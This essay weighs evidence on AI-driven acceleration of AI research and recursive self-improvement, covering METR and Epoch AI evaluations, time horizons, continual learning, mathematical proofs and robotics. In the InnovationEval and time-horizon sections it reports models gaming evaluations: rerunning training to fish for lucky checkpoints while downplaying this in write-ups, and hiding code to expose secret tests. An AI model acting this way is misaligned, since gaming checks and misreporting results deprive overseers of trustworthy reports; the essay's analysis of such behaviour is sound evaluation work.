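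This is the best reply to people who expect a long wait. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that to accept it, someone has to believe that AI research consists largely of work such as designing experiments and optimising complicated software, that much of this work reduces to software engineering, and that AI models are good at software engineering. Daniel could grant all of this and still ask about the part that doesn't reduce to software engineering. The reply also works only if extra AI labour is useful when the laboratory can't run many more experiments.

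### How far labour can replace experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a new training method has to try it out, which takes chips. Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how far one input can replace another. If *K* is experiment compute (the computing power used to try out ideas) and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today's level, then total research effort is

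*F* = [*γK*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight *γ* reflects how much computing matters compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. If *σ* is above 1, computing and labour are substitutes, and good researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. If *σ* equals 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

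Suppose *γ* is one half, experiment compute stays the same and AI multiplies research labour by 100. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1, so research effort *F* rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. No amount of extra labour could more than double it, because researchers would be waiting for chips. If σ is 1, effort rises 10-fold, and if σ is 2.58, about 35-fold. Duplicated work reduces the gains further. If λ is 0.5, progress in these three cases speeds up by factors of about 1.4, 3.2 and 6.

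AI researchers also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computing power for running AI models and computing power for experiments as separate inputs, and a shortage of either could slow research. If the laboratory gives half its experiment chips to its new AI researchers and σ is 0.5, total effort is 1/(0.5/0.5 + 0.5/100), slightly less than before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace staff with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and computing are good substitutes.

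They then repeated the calculation with a different measure of computing. A realistic experiment takes more computing power as leading models grow, so they counted how many near-full-scale experiments a company could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

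The two estimates disagree because one uses the price of a calculation, which fell, and the other uses the price of a full-scale experiment, which rose faster than salaries. Either way, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If they were buying calculations, they were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if computing could substitute for staff. But if they were buying full-scale experiments, they were spending more on the input whose price was rising faster, which makes sense only if staff couldn't replace it.

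Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption gives every company the same number of full-scale experiments every year, so the data can hardly show how companies respond when that number changes. The first estimate uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

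The true value probably depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. Scaling laws let researchers predict some results this way, but some methods, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, work much better on large models. Finding a missing idea of that kind would require large experiments, however many AI researchers were looking for it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

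Anthropic, which already uses a lot of AI labour, provides direct evidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the company's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

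Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of it.

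Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two to produce this result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. If σ is 1 and labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the increase at about 12 times.

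These figures count against a very low σ. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could never have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same conclusion about strong bottlenecks but thinks weaker ones could still take effect later. That is sensible, because large early gains from extra labour don't rule out a bottleneck soon after. At σ = 0.5, ten times the labour raises research effort by 82 per cent, but another tenfold increase adds only a further 9 per cent.

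Lorica writes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's published data don't separate the effect of labour from that of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers had been getting both more help from AI and more computing power.

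*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which case much of the speed-up came from an idea that people already had.

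This explanation is plausible for late 2025, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered then. It is less convincing for the whole of the following year, though METR's reasons for crediting AI with the recent pace are redacted. AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but the size of the speedup is uncertain.

Even a large speed-up on well-specified tasks would not answer Daniel's question. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar division of work across the industry. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results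 to pursue.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

Epoch AI's test InnovationEval comes closest to the search Daniel has in mind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which a model must invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

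On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the improvement that SDPO had brought. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, effectively nothing, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Checking for this takes human time, which reduces the value of the AI labour.

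Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble implementing ones they already knew. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Researchers who abandon ideas when their first attempts fail could think of the one they need and still discard it.

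The test is harsh in that it compares the models with SDPO, which was included because it worked. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found something as good, and most would probably have failed too. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. One paper is also a very small sample, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with others.

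### Results with and without a clear score

AI researchers have done much better at improving scores on existing measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Each behaviour already had a public benchmark. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

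For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat theirs, and starting the agents from the people's ideas brought no further improvement. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the people had only one attempt, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents had better ideas.

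Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar success on the problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor. A group of AI agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

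The agents did badly on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who judged the work, rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study, attributes the failure to a lack of creativity and judgement, but says more targeted training or better harnesses might supply them.

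| Task | Can a program score each attempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make code for training a small model run faster (Anthropic) | Yes | 52 times faster in April 2026, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times |
| Reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Best AI methods beat those of 28 researchers |
| Supervise a strong model with a weak one (Anthropic) | Yes | 97 per cent of the gap recovered, against 23 for people |
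| Invent a training method (Owen and Bye) | Yes | 15 and 2 per cent of the human method's gain |
| Answer the questions of two unpublished papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | No | Authors rejected both results |
| Choose the better of two research proposals (Baig, Joren and Benton) | No | 60 per cent agreement with experts, against an estimated 77 for people |

The usual explanation is that AI does well when a program can score each attempt and badly when it can't. This fits most of the results, but in Epoch AI's test the models had a clear score and still failed. Researchers can use a score to check whether a change helped, but it is of little use if none of the changes they think of brings a real improvement. In Epoch AI's test, the models then started exploiting random variation in the score instead.

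Work on smaller problems supports the same conclusion. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements. But people developed one of the deep contributions in 2024, a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21 per cent. The essay also describes an AI system whose version of a program for graphics chips beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The experts who set that task found its strategy similar to the best human ones, "but executed better".

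So far, the agents have been very good at improving existing methods and much less good at finding new kinds of method. This matters for Daniel because his problem may be fairly easy to score clearly. The score could start with the batch of unexplained invoices that he and Ruth set aside, along with tests of whether the model had lost any old skills. A laboratory could then set thousands of agents to work. But he wants a new training method, and Epoch AI's result is the best available guide to how well agents would do at finding one.

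More agents would help if each had a small, independent chance of thinking of the missing idea. But agents that share a model and have learned from the same papers may not be independent, and Sol's reliance on earlier methods is a bad sign. A million attempts clustered around existing ideas may include fewer good candidates than a thousand attempts further from them.

### Judging ideas before testing them

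When tests take a lot of computing power, skill at choosing which ideas to test can make up for a lack of chips. This skill is called research taste. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

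With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 45 and 55 per cent, and the best model's 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from luck, so the newer models aren't necessarily worse. But the companies that built them made great progress in mathematics and programming over the same months, and apparently none of it carried over to judging proposals.

Anthropic has a more encouraging result. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 64 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favours the models, because it uses only moments where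 the researcher had chosen badly. The improvement between models is still informative, although the judge was also a model and could share their preferences.

The two tests may measure different skills. Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to debugging, and the researcher soon finds out whether it worked. It may take years to learn whether a choice between research proposals was right, so developers have little feedback to train models on. Two further tests appeared in October. *TasteVal (2026)* compares models with human experts on experimental research, and *rTaste (2026)* tests judgement in the early stages of a project. Rerunning such tests regularly would be more useful than any single score. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that models' research-related abilities are also getting harder to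 measure, so the tests may not stay useful for long.

Poor judgement would also make AI agents' research harder to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* warns that when tasks are hard to check, people and agents can miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong result. Epoch AI's researchers found the inflated scores when they reviewed the two models' submissions. A laboratory running thousands of agents would have far more work to check.

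### Naam's doubts and the case for ordinary progress

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that even fully automated research would set off runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that each advance takes far more resources than the last, and that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the present pace. He still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and says that the data are poor and that he could be wrong.

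A loop sustains itself if each 1 per cent improvement in AI lets it do enough research to produce at least another 1 per cent. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, as he estimates, the first 1 per cent produces only another 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and all the later rounds together bring the total to between 1.11 and 1.25 per cent.

In September, Naam argued, among other things, that progress showed no sign of running away. METR's central figures suggest a feedback loop two to four times as strong as he estimated, but less than half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a rise in speed from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and each 1 per cent improvement leads to roughly another 0.4 per cent. At METR's lowest estimate, a speed-up of 1.1 times, the loop would be weaker than Naam estimated. The calculation assumes that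 improvements feed back quickly. If they take many months, the loop is stronger than the present pace suggests.

Automating AI research can matter even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Anthropic replies to sceptics that AI seldom advances through sudden insights. It argues that researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that AI can increasingly do this work for them. Doing ordinary research faster would produce better models sooner, and those models might have the judgement that today's lack. Davidson thinks that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

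This reply is persuasive if good research judgement is an engineering gap. Anthropic's test of next steps gives some evidence that it is, but the reruns of *TASTE* give some reason for doubt. Anthropic's account of the history is also a little too convenient, since most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach's team could reconstruct came from just two large changes. Anthropic concedes that larger training runs might not produce great judgement, and that further progress would then take a new idea. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

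There is a limit to what ordinary work can achieve if people still have to do part of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, unlimited computing can multiply research capacity by at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another, with a value below 1. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 10 when σ is close to zero and 100 when it is 0.5. If AI can do only half of them, the corresponding limits are 2 and 4. Limits of 10 or 100 would allow very fast progress on engineering gaps. A missing idea is more likely to depend on the tasks that remain with people.

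For example, suppose the chance of finding an idea is 5 per cent a year, which gives an even chance of finding it within about thirteen and a half years. If AI made every part of the search three times as fast, the wait for an even chance would fall to a little over four years. Suppose instead that researchers spend half their time thinking of approaches and deciding which to pursue, and the other half building and testing them. If AI made only the building and testing ten times as fast, the whole search would be about 1.8 times as fast, and the wait would be a little over seven years.

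## The obstacles named today and how each responds to resources

AI labour speeds up a search only where AI can do the work, so how much it helps depends on what the search is for. People who doubt that current methods will reach AGI tend to name the same six obstacles. Researchers have measured a few of these for years, but they have so little data on others that nobody can yet tell whether spending helps.

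### Reliability over long tasks

An agent can be capable of every step of a job and still fail it by building on one early mistake. METR tracks this with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert.

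METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which can be written

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

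The horizon has grown fast. In January 2026 the record was about five hours. Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by March that this was much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and the horizon was doubling roughly every 110 days. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer history, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

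The trend is more trustworthy than the individual readings. The Decoder points out that for much of 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 long tasks. METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable and added much longer tasks in November.

Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested in its usual harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to Research & Development World.

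ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

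An employer wants far better than even odds of success, but METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. The curve gives a rough estimate. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent one, *k* is about 0.86 and the 99 per cent horizon is about one two-hundredth of the 50 per cent one. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes. If both horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 per cent horizon reaches 40 hours in a little over two years.

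AI looks much less impressive on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people and a lot of unwritten background. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's chart to the best models of early September and gets an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. For research work inside the company, OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

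Naam is right that the gap is large, but an 80 per cent horizon is a harsh measure for real requests. Some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and if more than one in five are like that, even a perfect agent has no 80 per cent horizon. It is harder to explain away his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

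OpenAI's figures are also very uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They completed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, so a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

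Developers can spend money to train on longer tasks, improve the harness or have a second agent check the work. This has kept improving results on tasks a program can check, so the gap there is one of engineering. The case for a missing idea rests on tasks a program can't check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Sol's cheating also suggests that training against tests can teach a model to pass them without doing the work, and more of the same training might make that worse.

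### Practice for work that is hard to grade

In November METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its index of general capability, on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

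Reinforcement learning needs feedback, which is vague or arrives late for tasks such as choosing a research direction. A coding task gets feedback in minutes, but it might take two years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A developer could have agents make ten thousand such choices at once, but it would still have to wait two years for the results before adjusting the model's weights and starting the next round. Ten rounds of training would take twenty years on any budget.

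Using old decisions with known outcomes avoids the wait, but a model may simply recall those outcomes from its training data. The other main remedy is to pay experts, either to compare answers or to write detailed marking guides that another model applies. This is cheap by the industry's standards. At $150 an hour and three comparisons an hour, 100,000 comparisons would cost $5 million.

The best argument for calling the difficulty of grading some work an engineering gap is that following instructions once looked just as hard to grade, until preference training turned it into something companies could buy. The argument is good for tasks like writing a report or dealing politely with a customer, where an expert can recognise good work. It is weaker where experts disagree, as they sometimes did over the research proposals in *TASTE*, because a model trained on their labels might just learn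 the field's current fashions.

A shortage of ordinary text is less worrying. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, granted in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that there was some truth in the fear of running out of data, but said developers were still getting more out of the data and network designs they already had. Nobody has shown how far the gains from practice on gradable tasks carry over to other tasks. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously and got somewhat faster progress on software tasks, but no very large jump. That spending raised coding scores, but there is very little evidence on whether it improves judgement.

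### Learning after deployment and lasting memory

People who disagree about whether AI can learn continually are often talking about different things.

Sometimes they mean a longer context, which is the text a model can use while it answers. The clerk's explanation worked for the rest of the session because it stayed in the context. With standard attention, ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many comparisons, though developers have found variants that need less computation. A clerk who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about five million a year. Several commercial models accept around a million word fragments, or some 750,000 words, which is less than two months of the clerk's work.

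Sometimes they mean notes that the harness stores. The notes can be any length, but the software has to find the right one, and a person or the model has to have put the lesson into words. Nobody has done that for most of what goes into a feel for how a firm does business.

Daniel means changing the weights. Here there is a well-known difficulty, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since 1989. Training on a new example shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty on that example. For a small step of size *η*, the penalty on an old task changes by roughly

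Δ*L*_old ≈ −*η* (∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new),

where each gradient ∇*L* lists how strongly the penalty responds to each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the new thing also helps with the old one. If they point in opposite directions, the model gets worse at the old task. With billions of weights and thousands of old skills, some will always be on the losing side.

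The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which works but means repeating much of the earlier training to make a few corrections. A developer can instead leave the main weights alone and train a small extra set for each customer, much as the NVARC team did for each ARC puzzle. This protects the old skills but doesn't combine what the model learns from different customers. Developers could also retrain the whole model every few months on the corrections they have collected. That works well for conventions that thousands of firms share, but does little to help the model handle one merchant's unusual supplier.

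In January 2026 Hassabis said Google's new Personal Intelligence feature was a first small step, but he wanted something deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. He said a technique that changes the model over time "has not been cracked yet". He pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as the best earlier work, but said nobody knew whether its methods would work in the messy real world. Google has as much money and talent as anyone, so his admission carries more weight than an outsider's doubts.

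This obstacle has no figure comparable to the time horizon. Context and notes produced part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3. Both improve readily with more money, and they may be enough for a great many jobs. Ruth could reasonably say that an employer doesn't care where a lesson is stored. If she is right, an idea is still missing, but hardly anyone needs it. Daniel's best reply is that researchers have known about forgetting for more than thirty-five years, and the known remedies still cost more with every lesson the model has to keep.

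### The amount of data needed to learn something new

Chinchilla's training text contained 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words. That is roughly ten thousand times the number a thirteen-year-old has heard and read, which is perhaps 100 million. The comparison is unfair because Chinchilla could supply far more facts than any child, and because children also learn from what they see and touch, with brains already prepared by evolution.

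A more useful measure is how much practice a system needs to learn one new skill. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a very high level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. AlphaStar then played millions of games against copies of itself. By comparison, a keen person gets good at StarCraft in a few thousand games.

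Language models have changed this situation more than sceptics usually admit. After pretraining on vast amounts of data, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. With a good harness, some models complete the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people need. Systems without pretraining are improving but are still well behind people.

Computing power can make up for some of the missing data. Larger models learn more from each fragment, a model can read the same text about four times before repetition loses much of its value, and developers can generate variations on the examples they have. But these remedies need existing examples to work from, and some tasks have very few. A factory with ten recorded breakdowns of a particular pump can't get much more out of them by buying chips, and the wine merchant's oddest supplier may send only four invoices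 a year.

The argument for a missing idea is unusually concrete, because the human brain proves that some method of learning needs far less data than current models use. Nobody knows what that method is or what steps would lead to it. The gap may not matter, though, because a developer can train a model once and copy it, while a person's education serves only that person. A trillion words of training data spread over ten million users comes to 100,000 words each, about the length of a novel. On that view, data efficiency matters only where little data exists, as with rare faults, new sciences and the habits of a single firm. Forecasters rarely try to estimate how much of the economy depends on these, and doing so is hard.

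### New concepts and questions

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that coming up with an important new conjecture is much harder than solving an existing one. He thought the systems of January 2026 were nowhere near able to come up with one. The rest of the year provided a striking test of AI's ability to solve existing conjectures.

In May an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known Paul Erdős problem about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function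 equals zero, which determines how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

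It is unclear whether the proof shows that AI can form new concepts. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof's 17 million lines contain a new idea, but nobody has found it yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

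It is also unclear how to divide the credit. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A partial result in August came after Anthropic asked Claude for a full proof and Claude instead extended ideas that mathematicians already had. The basic idea behind Alpöge's related work on fluid equations came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had been developing it for years.

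The race to find elliptic curves of high rank shows the difference between searching and theorising more clearly. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. If two points on the curve have coordinates that are fractions, the line through them usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points that generate infinite families this way. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

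Finding such curves suits AI very well because there are endless candidates to try and a program can confirm each success. But mathematicians also want to know whether ranks have a limit, and more records cannot settle that, since a curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit is at least 32. The question was still open in late November, and answering it probably takes a theory.

Proving a stated conjecture and inventing a theory overlap. Évariste Galois arrived at the concept of a group, now used throughout mathematics and physics, while working out which equations can be solved by a formula. A hard enough target can force someone to invent. But the target also helps the inventor a great deal, because they can use it to judge whether a new concept is useful. METR gave models no such target when it asked them to think up evaluations worth running, and its staff wanted none of the results. The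 models that tried to invent a training method for Epoch AI had a clear score to improve and still made almost no progress.

The case for calling this an engineering gap is that better models have achieved every step so far, including steps that experts had put decades away. People who said the Riemann hypothesis needed a missing idea were wrong, which is a reason for caution about saying the same of the next step. The opposing case is that all the celebrated results began with a question a person had asked, often long ago. Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

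Better evidence may come soon. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, they can see what ideas a person needed and look for the same ones in Claude's version.

### Acting in the physical world

Hassabis counts physical skill as part of AGI and said in January that robotics was still a long way off. On 10 November his company, Google DeepMind, announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. General-purpose language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The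 best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Both figures fall short of what a factory would want. If a robot has a 96 per cent chance of handling one part correctly, it has only a 44 per cent chance of getting through twenty parts without a mistake. The trial was also a company's own proof of concept on a known task, and the other test took place in a simulation.

Robots practice more slowly than software because each attempt takes time on a physical machine, but money can buy more practice. A robot that needs two minutes to pack a box can try 720 times a day, so a hundred robots working around the clock would make about a million attempts in two weeks. Variety is harder to buy. Packing a million boxes on one production line doesn't teach a robot much about working in an unfamiliar kitchen, where drawers might stick or a dog bowl might be on the floor.

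Developers have people steer robots by hand to record good examples. They also train robots in simulation, where attempts are easy to repeat but friction and soft objects never behave quite as they do in reality. Hassabis puts more hope in models that generate video. To make a realistic clip of water pouring into a glass, a model must have learned something about how water moves, and a robot could use such a model to predict the result of an action before taking it. He admits that the models' physics isn't accurate yet.

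The precedent of driverless cars suggests that robotics faces an engineering gap that will take many years to close. The case for a missing idea rests on the obstacles already discussed. A plumber learns a new fitting in one or two tries. If robots always need thousands, they will be confined to places where the same task repeats, though these include a lot of factories.

### Sorting the six

The table orders the obstacles from most to least like an engineering gap, though the order of the bottom three is close to a guess. The obstacles also overlap, since a way of learning lasting skills from a handful of examples would help with at least three of them. "Thin" marks entries where there are only a few small tests or no agreed measure.

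| Obstacle | Does a known method reduce it? | Is progress predictable from spending? | Can many people share the work? | Can anyone specify the steps? | Evidence | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
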